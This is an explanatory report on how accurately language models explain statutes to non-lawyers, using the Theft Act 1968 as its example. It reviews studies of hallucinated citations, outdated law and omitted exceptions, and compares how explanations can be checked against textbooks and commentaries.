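# How reliably language models explain statutes to laypeople, and how to check their explanations against legal textbooks

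## Statutes, legal textbooks and language models: the background

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed as a written text. Lawyers work out what a statute means from the text itself, from the decisions of courts that have applied it, and from textbooks in which experts explain both. Most other people have no legal textbook at hand, and many of them now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT for an explanation, meaning a statement in plain language of what the law means. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that generate text after training on a very large collection of writing. The explanation arrives within seconds and usually reads well, but it is harder for laypeople to tell whether it is right, because they often don't know enough law to notice an error such as a missing exception.

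Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that 24% of US adults have already used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% would consider it. It also found that 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software, including AI tools, to law firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that clients are turning to AI. Its page for the report gives no sample size. The consumer survey for its *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) covered 1,000 adults, and a 2026 survey of similar size would be large enough for a rough national estimate.

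A British survey found a lower rate than Clio's 24%. For *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the charity JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab questioned 3,287 people online between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. They made up about 7% of the whole sample. Much of the difference is probably because Clio counted anyone who had put a legal question to AI, whether or not they had a dispute. Among the British respondents with a dispute, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone.

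People may be more willing to ask AI legal questions than these numbers suggest. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reported a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, in which 39% would consider asking AI a legal question instead of a solicitor. As a reason for using AI in place of a professional, 29% said that the advice was easy to verify. That is optimistic for explanations of statutes because of how statutes are put together.

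### The parts of a provision

A statute consists of numbered provisions, each setting out one rule. British Acts call them sections and divide them into subsections and lettered paragraphs; many European codes call them articles. A typical provision attaches a legal effect to a set of conditions, and each condition that must hold before the provision applies is called an element. British drafters try to make this structure easy to see. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), written for the lawyers who draft UK government bills, recommends stating the effect before the conditions and using few cross-references. But the draft must above all be accurate and effective, so a section that follows this advice can still be hard to read.

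A small word can change what a statute requires. Law Wales' *Tips on using legislation*, an official guide for readers of Acts, gives an example with three conditions for registration: living in Wales, being a British citizen, and being registered in an EU member state. Because the conditions are joined by "and", an applicant must meet all three, whereas with "or" any one would be enough.

Statutory definitions come in two main kinds. A definition that says what a word "means" is exhaustive, while one that says what it "includes" only settles some doubtful cases and leaves the rest to ordinary usage. Either kind may appear in the section that uses the word, at the end of that part of the Act, or near the end of the whole Act, and may apply to only some of the places where the word appears. Oxford University Press' *Guidance on how to use a statute book* calls finding definitions "an essential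 step".

An exception is a condition under which a rule does not apply even though its elements are met. Law Wales warns that a section may state a general rule while its exceptions appear elsewhere in the Act. Cross-references link these provisions, and some also establish which one takes priority. For example, if section X is "subject to" section Y, then Y prevails where the two conflict. A reader who has found one relevant section may therefore have only part of the rule and no way to tell from the page how much is missing.

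### Theft as an example

The law of theft in England and Wales is a compact example of all this. Under section 1 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a person is guilty of theft if he or she "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another" and intends to deprive the other person of it permanently. Lawyers divide this definition into five elements: dishonesty, appropriation, property, belonging to another, and the intention permanently to deprive. Sections 2 to 6 cover these elements in the same order, one per section, and under section 1(3) they govern how section 1 is read.

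Section 2 mostly lists cases in which an appropriation is not dishonest. These are where the person believes that they have a legal right to the property, that the owner would consent if the owner knew the circumstances, or that the owner cannot be identified by taking reasonable steps. Trustees and personal representatives cannot rely on the last of these beliefs for property that came to them in that role. The section does not require the belief to be reasonable. Strictly, such a belief negates an element of theft rather than creating an exception to it. Under section 2(2), someone who takes property may be dishonest even if they are willing to pay for it.

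"Appropriates" is not an everyday word, and section 3 defines it more broadly than a reader might guess. It covers any assumption of an owner's rights, even by someone who first came by the property innocently and assumed those rights later. Someone who takes home the wrong umbrella by mistake has not stolen it, but deciding to keep it after discovering the mistake can be an appropriation. Under section 3(2), a person who pays for a bicycle in good faith and later learns that the seller had no right to sell it does not commit theft by keeping it.

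Section 6 qualifies the last element, on which the plain words of section 1 are most misleading. A person can count as intending permanent deprivation "without meaning the other permanently to lose the thing itself" if they intend to treat it as their own to dispose of, regardless of the owner's rights. Borrowing counts only when its length and circumstances make it equivalent to an outright taking. A standard classroom example is the borrower who returns a season ticket after it has expired, so that the owner gets the card back but can no longer use it. Section 6(2) also covers a person who, for their own purposes and without the owner's authority, parts with someone else's property on terms for its return that they may be unable to meet. The usual example is pawning a friend's watch.

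Sections 4 and 5 similarly explain the middle elements, "property" and "belonging to another". Section 4(1) defines property by listing things it includes. Section 4(3) contains an exception that has its own exception. Picking wild mushrooms on another person's land is not stealing, unless the picker does it for reward, for sale or for some other commercial purpose. Under section 5(4), money that a person receives by someone else's mistake and has a duty to pay back still belongs to the payer for the purposes of theft.

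Even a perfectly faithful paraphrase of section 1(1), on its own, would therefore make theft seem broader than it is to honest finders and innocent buyers, and narrower than it is to some borrowers. Conduct that is not theft can also still be unlawful, since section 12 creates a separate offence of taking a vehicle without authority. The example is convenient because its text is stable. The government's site, legislation.gov.uk, shows the *Theft Act 1968* as up to date with changes known to be in force by 19 July 2026, and its later revised text of section 2 has the same wording as its 2001 version.

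### What courts and textbooks add

Even the full Act does not state the whole rule. Oxford University Press, in study material for one of its textbooks, describes section 2(1) as a "partial, negative definition" of dishonesty, and no other section says what dishonesty is. "Dishonestly" is what lawyers would call a vague term, meaning that the statute does not fix its limits. Drafters sometimes leave such gaps deliberately. Law Wales gives the example of "ordinarily resident", which Acts use without explanation because the courts have already worked through most of its complications and a drafter could not foresee every case.

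When judges have to fill such a gap, they start from the ordinary meaning of the words, depart from it if it produces an absurd result, and look to the purpose of the legislation to settle what remains unclear. They read a section in the light of the whole statute. In England and Wales, the decisions of the higher courts then bind the lower ones, so an interpretation becomes part of what the provision means even though its wording stays the same. The courts supplied the test for dishonesty and decided whether a person can appropriate something with the owner's consent. Comparing a chatbot's explanation with the text of the Act will therefore not reveal an error about either point.

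A textbook closes much of that gap. "Textbook" here means any expert's published account of an area of law, from a student text to a multi-volume treatise. Its author states the rule, gathers the exceptions from across the Act, reports what the courts have decided, and argues about the questions still open. Annotated editions of statutes do a similar job by printing explanations alongside the text. They also give details of relevant cases and other legislation, as the University of Reading's *Finding legislation* notes. The "reference account" is the passage or expert answer that someone checks an explanation against.

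A legal textbook does not bind a court, so an English judge may find it persuasive and follow it, or reject it as wrong. Academic writing can still have considerable influence. In 1986 the House of Lords, then the highest court, overruled its own decision from the previous year on criminal attempts, and Lord Bridge acknowledged the help of a scathing article by the academic lawyer Glanville Williams.

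Expert writing carries more weight in civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on comprehensive codes. In Germany, a court's ruling generally does not formally bind other courts in later cases (rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court are the main exception), and lawyers rely heavily on commentaries, books that go through a code section by section, often word by word, collecting the decisions and scholarly views on each and identifying the prevailing opinion. Judges routinely cite commentaries, which are not binding either, but a lawyer who departs from the leading ones is expected to explain why. Commentaries are also convenient reference accounts because they already follow the order of the elements, whereas an English textbook may spread its treatment of one section across a chapter.

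### Information and advice

A statement of what section 1 means is legal information. Legal advice applies the law to one person's circumstances and tells them where they stand or what to do. The practical difference is who looks for the facts. Max Beckett of Uswitch, quoted by Rose, said that a chatbot can respond only to what the user has given it, while a solicitor is trained to ask for details that could change the position. This slightly understates what chatbots can do, since they can ask questions too, but the user still has to recognise which facts matter.

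Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, gives an example from contract law. A business owner asks a chatbot whether a late shipment entitles her to cancel a supply contract, and it points her to the right paragraph of the agreement. She doesn't mention that she had emailed the supplier and agreed to wait another week, so she may still get into trouble by acting on that paragraph. Davies is a defence lawyer with a financial interest in keeping clients, but the example does not depend on that interest.

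Laypeople do not separate requests for legal information from requests for legal advice. "What does the Theft Act say about lost property?" is a request for information and "can I keep this phone?" is a request for advice, but the same person may type both within a minute. In England and Wales anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, but clients of regulated solicitors also get professional oversight and an established way to complain. US states generally reserve legal advice to licensed lawyers. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* warns that a person who uses an AI legal tool directly may have neither oversight nor a way to complain. The Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, also estimates that about 32% of adults with a legal problem receive no professional support. Their realistic alternative to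 a chatbot's answer may be a search engine or a relative.

### How a chatbot arrives at its answer

A general-purpose language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the question and of what it has written so far. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment across a very large body of text, then train it further to give useful replies. What it learns about the Theft Act is spread over billions of numerical settings, and it has no stored copy of the Act to consult. It may well reproduce a much-quoted section word for word but blend an obscure one with neighbouring sections or with a similar law from another country. Its training also can't teach it about later changes to the law. Alternatively, in a process called retrieval, software fetches legal texts from a database or through a web search and supplies them to the model before it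 answers. Retrieval can make the answer current and give the reader a link to follow, but the software may fetch section 1 without section 2, or an out-of-date version of both, and the model may misinterpret the text it receives. With or without retrieval, the model can produce a hallucination, which is a statement of law, a citation or a quotation that it made up or that its source does not support. Many chatbots search for some questions and answer others from training alone, so a test result means little unless the testers recorded which method the chatbot used.

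### Four meanings of "reliable"

Suppose someone finds a phone on a bus, keeps it, and asks a chatbot whether that is theft. The answer could be reliable or unreliable in four separate ways.

The first question is whether an explanation covers the right law. Even a flawless account of the Theft Act 1968 is the wrong answer for someone who finds lost property in Glasgow, because Scotland has its own law of theft, which comes from the courts. An explanation based on an old version of a statute has the same problem.

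The chatbot also has to state the whole rule. If it lists the five elements but leaves out section 2, a finder who sincerely believed that nobody could trace the owner will think they are a thief. If it mentions section 2 but leaves out the part of section 3 about later keeping, a finder who has since learned the owner's name may think they can't be guilty of theft because they picked the phone up innocently.

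An explanation can include every part of the rule and still interpret it badly, especially when the rule contains vague terms. The chatbot may define "dishonestly" in whatever sense sounds natural, or by a test that the courts have since dropped, and nothing in the wording of the Act will contradict it.

Finally, the reader may misunderstand the explanation. The finder may be given the right law, complete and soundly interpreted, and still come away believing that finders are keepers, or that section 2 protects anyone who did not bother to look for the owner. Someone has to question the finder to discover this, because the misunderstanding does not show in the text of the explanation.

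## Finding the right law: recall, jurisdiction and date

To explain a provision correctly, a chatbot needs the current text of the right section of the right Act, for the right country. It can get this wrong whether it recalls the text or looks it up, and readers can't tell from the fluency of the explanation whether it used the right section.

### How an explanation can start from the wrong text

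In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked with licensed lawyers to sort the mistakes that legal AI systems make on Chinese law into 27 classes. Four of these classes concern the source of law.

The crudest error is source fabrication, where the model cites a law that does not exist. Their example is "Article 1300" of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. An English equivalent would be section 50 of the Theft Act 1968, which ends at section 36. This is also the easiest error to catch, because anyone who looks up the number will find nothing.

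A real provision cited for the wrong rule is harder to catch than an invented one. For example, an answer might cite Article 1062 of the Civil Code for a married couple's shared debts, when that article deals with their shared property. A reader who checks only that Article 1062 exists will miss the error.

Models sometimes cite the right article but the wrong paragraph. Zhou and colleagues call this a granularity error and give the example of citing the second paragraph of Article 142 instead of the first. Such an error can matter to a layperson. In section 2 of the Theft Act, the first subsection covers what is not dishonest and the second covers what may be, so a model that confused them could reverse the message.

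Hierarchy errors are confusions about a law's rank, its territory or the body that issued it. A model makes one when it treats a local regulation as overriding a statute, or when it applies another country's rule. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, gives an example from within the UK, in which Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, wrongly told an imaginary pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland.

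This scheme has no separate category for outdated law, which is a gap when the subject is statutes. Zhou and colleagues list as a wrong deadline the statement that the general limitation period for civil claims in China is two years. The period is now three years, but it was two until 2017. A model that gives the old figure has probably learned the earlier rule rather than confused one deadline with another.

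In *Is ChatGPT Any Good at Legal Research*, Bennett (2024), a law librarian, describes asking GPT-4 with a web-search plug-in for the text of section 224 of Britain's Sentencing Act 2020. This was in July 2023, and the section had changed twice since the model's training data ended. GPT-4 returned the original version, with a warning that later changes were missing. When Bennett asked for the text with its amendments, it gave the current wording with one subsection misnumbered. Most people, unlike Bennett, would not know that there were amendments to ask for.

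The Theft Act is an easy test for models on this point because its wording is famous and stable. Success with section 1 would be weak evidence that a model could handle an obscure section of a benefits Act that Parliament amended last spring.

### What models recall without looking anything up

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave three models 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in the 189 answers. Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 381 (14.8%) were hallucinations, meaning that the name or number matched no actual law or that the quoted content contradicted the source. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinations. A likely reason for the gap is that many documents repeat the articles of a national code, while most judgments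 appear in far fewer places. The high rate for precedents is a problem when a model explains words like "dishonestly", whose meaning comes from the courts.

The 14.8% does not measure errors in explanations, and it probably understates the share of unsuitable citations, because a model that cited a real but irrelevant article passed this check. The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, which were released between early 2024 and April 2025 and have since been replaced. With no examples or statutes in the prompt, 34.7% of the mentions of laws and precedents by o3, the newest of the three, were hallucinations, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's lower rate came partly from citing very little. It made 103 mentions, compared with o3's 681, and the experts gave o3's answers much higher marks.

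*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tests separately whether models can recognise the law and whether they can state it without answer options. The study put 1,042 questions to 15 models without web access, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, which had four options each, accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. On the 737 questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.451 for correctness.

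The 90% and 45% scores are not directly comparable because they use different scales. The 45% comes mostly from comparing the claims in an answer with those in an expert's reference answer, and a model loses marks both for leaving claims out and for adding claims that the expert did not make. A sound answer can therefore score well below 100%. In a sample of the answers, human experts judged 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer, while a model judge (a language model used to grade another model's answers) had accepted only 8.8%. Even 41.8% is low, though, and explaining a statute to a layperson always means stating the law rather than picking it from four options.

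The citations show more directly whether the models found the right law. For 350 of the questions, the model judge sorted 5,140 citations by whether the cited law supported the claim. It classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as citing a real but wrong law, and 1.6% as citing a law that does not exist. A quick look-up to confirm that the cited law exists would therefore miss most of these errors.

The pooled figure of 53.2% is a poor guide to any particular chatbot, because the share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. A person using one of the leading models can probably expect better than the average. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which could have biased the results, but human checkers agreed with its findings of bad citations in 91% of cases, and it marked its own answers more harshly than most.

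The models were weakest on exact references. Of the ten written questions with the lowest scores, seven asked only for a fact, and four of those asked which article of a 2022 statute on conciliation contained a given rule. A recent statute has had less time to appear in the documents that models learn from.

Manrique and colleagues also give reason to doubt two checks that a layperson might try. One is to ask a second chatbot. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The other is to trust an answer that seems to address the question directly. Across 11,055 written answers, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between how directly an answer addressed the question and how correct it was.

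### Questions about public services in the UK

Laypeople usually ask whether they qualify for something, rather than about a section by number, and the answer may depend on which part of the country they live in and what the rules are this year. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a set of such questions for the Open Data Institute. They had a language model write 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the UK government's website, in the style of people asking for advice in online forums. For the test, seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500.

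Average scores ran from 0.745 for Kimi K2 to 0.873 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A score of 1 would mean that an answer contained as much supported information as the reference answer and nothing unsupported. Every model's median was above its average, which indicates many good answers and some much worse ones. The Open Data Institute's examples of bad answers include one from Llama 3.1 8B stating that a parent must have a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another, from GPT-OSS-20B, restricted Guardian's Allowance to guardians of a child who had died, when the question was about caring for a child whose parents had died. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the time.

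The scores are probably too generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the reference answers, which were only about 500 characters long. Its median score of 0.92 is possible only if the reference answer supported at least six in seven of its claims, which seems unlikely for so short a text. The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, may have marked claims as supported merely because the reference answer didn't contradict them. However, Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgments and found only minor differences.

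Majithia and colleagues mention no search tool in their paper, so their test probably measured recall. They acknowledge that Gov.uk changes constantly but their reference answers do not. Over time, the benchmark will therefore start to penalise models for being up to date rather than out of date.

### What supplying the text repairs

The obvious remedy is to look the law up, and the LaborBench benchmark measured how much that helps. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months a year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, and publish the result as 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned these tables into 3,700 questions, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. They tested five models on yes-or-no questions: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek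 V3. Several of these were their makers' small, cheap models at the time, and all five are now old.

Hariri and Ho report a best accuracy of 0.68, though their tables contain slightly higher figures for Gemini (0.70 on average and 0.72 with the best search method). Random guessing would score about 0.5.

They also used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds. F1 is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only if both are high. Retrieval raised average F1 from 0.48 to 0.67, a gain of 0.18 before rounding. Most of the gain came from recall, which rose from 0.52 to 0.81, while precision rose only from 0.45 to 0.57. With access to the statutes, the models missed far fewer existing rules but still reported many that do not exist.

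An F1 of 0.67 is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that answers "yes" to every question gets the same score if half the correct answers are "yes". Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

A model can misread a statute even when it has the right text. Colorado's law counts someone as an employer if they employed at least one person on each of 20 days in a year, each day in a different week. The federal statute has practically the same wording. Gemini correctly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days but gave the federal one as 20 weeks, and so reported a difference that doesn't exist. The mistake is understandable, because the Department's own tables call the federal test the "20 Weeks/$1,500 Rule". Gemini probably used this shorthand, which is harmless among specialists, in place of the statutory wording.

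The main difficulty came after the right section had been retrieved. In 30 outputs that Hariri and Ho checked by hand, the five retrieved texts included the right section 93% of the time, but the models cited it in only 73% of cases. When they did cite it, they answered correctly only 79% of the time. F1 also varied widely by state, from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas, and Hariri and Ho could not find out why.

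More specialised tools did not necessarily do better. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the survey tools of Westlaw and Lexis+, two paid legal databases, on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. The tools' accuracies were 58% and 64%, respectively. The Lexis+ tool changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had built, reached 83%. Before a model reads a provision, STARA attaches its definitions, cross-references and parent provisions, which probably explains much of the difference.

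Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were genuine provisions the Department's lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raises STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, but only five of the 47 apparent false alarms they checked from Westlaw were genuine provisions, so a full correction would probably still have left the commercial tools less accurate than STARA.

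The remaining errors show that an answer can link to a real statute and still be wrong. Asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA cited a real section of the current code but reported a method that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. Indiana's code also retains a method for claims filed before July 2012. Both rules still appear among the laws in force, and only a date in the text shows that they don't apply to new claimants. In two other cases, STARA cited a different state's law. States such as Utah and Oregon use regulations or official policy to set out whether an unemployed person may look only for part-time work, so a search of the statutes alone won't find the rule.

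The Japanese study also found mixed results. When Choi and colleagues added the relevant articles to a prompt that already contained sample answers, the share of mentions that were hallucinated fell from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, and only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. These figures include mentions of precedents, which the added articles could not supply.

The UK government has built its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, on this principle. It searches source material, and a model writes the answer (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that it scored higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, and that its inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. This is the government's assessment of its own product, but the pattern is plausible. Supplying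 the official text should prevent most invented benefits, but it does much less to prevent missing conditions.

### What searching the web leaves unrepaired

Ordinary chatbots usually search the open web, where nobody has picked out the relevant statute in advance. When Bennett asked GPT-4 which UK law covers unfair dismissal during maternity leave, it relied mainly on a charity's website and gave no statutory references. When pressed for them, it correctly named section 99 of the Employment Rights Act 1996. When Bennett then asked for the current text, it cited legislation.gov.uk, but the wording matched neither the current section nor any earlier version that Bennett could find. That was in 2023, and chatbots search far better now, but readers still have to open a cited link to check whether the answer came from it.

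Researchers tested current AI products with search on the voting rules for the US midterm elections of November 2026. These rules vary between states and even counties, and States United's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who gets the wrong state's rule or last year's can miss a deadline. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October's data, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

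Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so someone relying on them could have missed the chance to register. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

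A lack of sources cannot explain these errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) counts 1,571,181 citations across the project's 151,872 answers, or about ten per answer. An earlier study, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), found more failures, reporting in September that nearly a third of the chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Much of the difference may come from counting incomplete answers, which can be just as harmful to a reader with a deadline.

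Some chatbot errors come from the websites that chatbots use. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for the Washington Post with addresses in every US county. They traced many of the mistakes to inaccurate websites that appeared to have used AI to produce their text. Their test concerned races and candidates, not legal rules, but an inaccurate web page about lost property could cause the same kind of error.

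Developers can reduce this risk by connecting the chatbot to a source that someone keeps up to date. OpenAI announced in an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors it for changes. Schaul and Duncan still found significant errors, although both OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships of this kind. Most statutes also have no equivalent of Democracy Works. An official database may keep the text current, but nobody works out which parts apply to the person asking.

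Better tools do not remove the problem either. In LexAgentHallu, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could search a database of Chinese statutes, look up the exact text of an article and search the web if needed. They still made at least one error of legal substance in 88% to 91% of their attempts. That figure does not measure how often they err on everyday questions, because Zhou and colleagues kept only multiple-choice and similar questions that six other models had failed on all four tries, and they counted even a single slip anywhere in the reasoning. Their model judge's assessments also differed from those of human experts about 13% of the time.

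In the same test, even when the systems answered a closed question correctly, their reasoning contained at least one substantive legal error 68% of the time on average. This is more worrying than the first result for someone who wants the law explained. A person who finds a phone could be told correctly that keeping it may be theft, but be given the wrong section of the law as the reason.

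## Definitions, exceptions and cross-references

A chatbot can have the current text of the right section and still misstate the rule, most simply by leaving out an exception. For example, an explanation of section 4(3) of the Theft Act misleads a reader who sells mushrooms at a market if it states that picking wild mushrooms on someone else's land is not stealing but omits the exception for picking them to sell.

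Mistakes about defined words are harder to notice, because the reader already has a meaning in mind. The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An explanation that describes risk only as the chance of something going wrong leaves out severity. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) uses this definition in the easiest of three sample questions from its 110-question test on the Act. Another is when a general-purpose AI model counts as having "systemic risk". It does if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it, so an explanation that required both would make the category far too narrow.

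In the hardest sample, the answer depends on cross-references. A contractor runs a region's gas supply with an AI system that it has adapted and rebranded. It doesn't have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but working this out means reading Article 6 with Annex III to classify the system, and then Article 27, which imposes the duty but excludes this entry in the annex. Article 25 settles the separate question of whether the contractor now has the duties of a provider. A model that applied only the general rule in Article 27 would wrongly tell the contractor that it must do the assessment.

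Some references lead to documents outside the statute. In a case study from *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026), the references lead from an article of an enforcement decree to a separate document of cost standards, which contains the provision on international joint research.

### An exception to an exception

An invented rule can show who is misled when an explanation leaves something out. Suppose a town requires every market stallholder to have a licence, unless the stallholder is 65 or over, unless the stall sells alcohol. The second "unless" cancels the exemption for stalls that sell alcohol, so a stallholder needs a licence if they are under 65, sell alcohol, or both. The table compares this rule with three shorter explanations.

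| Stallholder | Full rule | "Everyone needs a licence" | "You need a licence unless you are 65 or over" | "You need a licence unless you are 65 or over or sell alcohol" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no alcohol | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Under 65, sells alcohol | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed (wrong) |
| 65 or over, no alcohol | Not needed | Needed (wrong) | Not needed | Not needed |
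| 65 or over, sells alcohol | Needed | Needed | Not needed (wrong) | Not needed (wrong) |

The first explanation may make a retired vegetable seller pay for a licence they don't need, or put them off trading. The second is closer to the full rule, but its remaining error is more dangerous, because an older wine seller who relies on it will break the law. The third is wrong for everyone who sells alcohol because it treats the final "unless" as another exemption, an easy mistake since the English sentence can be read that way.

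These errors have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 10 of the town's 100 stallholders are 65 or over, and two of those 10 sell alcohol. "Everyone needs a licence" is then right for 92 of the 100 people, and the second explanation is right for 98. Both would score well on a test about randomly chosen stallholders, although all the errors affect the people for whom the drafter wrote the exceptions. Researchers therefore often deliberately test unusual cases, which reveals the errors but makes them look more common than they are in everyday use.

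### GPT-4 on Cypriot land law

In *Assessing ChatGPT's legal reasoning in statutory land consolidation* (*Land Use Policy*, 2026), Demetriou found several of these errors in ChatGPT's answers to 100 questions about the Cypriot law on land consolidation. In land consolidation, the authorities pool scattered farm plots and redistribute them in a more usable form. ChatGPT's scores fell as the questions became harder.

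| Type of question | Example | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and basic facts | What are the two main conditions for a majority decision? | 27 | 98.1% |
| Procedure | Can any landowner be elected to the Land Consolidation Committee? | 32 | 83.6% |
| Combining several provisions | Can an owner divide 8,000 m² of irrigated land between two children? | 31 | 81.5% |
| Interpretation | Can the owner bring new evidence after the appeal deadline? | 10 | 55.0% |

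These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were right. Each answer received a single mark from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, for its correctness, completeness, clarity and depth of interpretation. An answer had to identify the correct legal authority to score highly. But an answer with a significant omission could get 0.5, so one that left out an exception might lose only half the marks. The overall mean was 84%, but only 54 answers received full marks.

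Demetriou, who has worked on land consolidation in Cyprus for 25 years, marked the answers first, and a specialist with about 40 years' experience reviewed them. On a sample of 25 answers, the two agreed 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between graders after correcting for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the sample was small and Demetriou had also compiled the questions.

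The average mark of 55% for interpretation came from five full marks, one half mark and four zeros, the only set of marks that fits the published mean and standard deviation. Someone asking a hard question therefore had about an even chance of an excellent answer and a 40% chance of a useless one. These estimates are rough because there were only ten questions, and the true rate of excellent answers could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

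Demetriou lists the kinds of error but does not count them. On procedural questions, the model left out exceptions and fallback procedures. On harder ones, it sometimes relied on general ideas such as fairness instead of the Cypriot provision, or described procedures that do not exist. It also attributed other authorities' decisions to the Minister, which could send a landowner to the wrong office. Demetriou also criticises words such as "generally" and "sometimes", which may be accurate but only suggest that an exception exists, not whether it applies to the reader.

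The study provides little evidence about current chatbots because it used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which Demetriou tested in April 2024. Demetriou also gives conflicting accounts of whether the model had the legal texts. He describes uploading the legislation and official circulars before asking the questions, but then writes that the model received no legal texts before the evaluation. In the conclusion, he attributes the weaker results mainly to the uploaded documents being in Greek. The model's errors were mostly errors of reading if it had the documents, but many may have been errors of recall if it didn't.

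### Nested exceptions and unannounced changes

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave each model the full rules along with the facts of each case. Their 225 scenarios cover two requirements for British citizenship, an invented Act on spacecraft crews, and an insurance policy modelled on real ones. All three work for Aethis, a company developing a rival product in which a language model translates the law into formal rules and conventional software applies them. They have an interest in showing that chatbots fail, but they have published their scenarios and test software so that others can check the results.

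The leading models answered all 99 citizenship scenarios correctly. The citizenship rules offer several alternative routes but no long chains of exceptions. The spacecraft Act, which does have such a chain, is harder. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Those aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case.

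In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. In one of the seven it got wrong, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence, apparently because it treated the exemption for experienced pilots as dependent on age. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven scenarios ten more times and got no correct answers, so a user who asked again to be safe would have received the same wrong answer and probably trusted it more.

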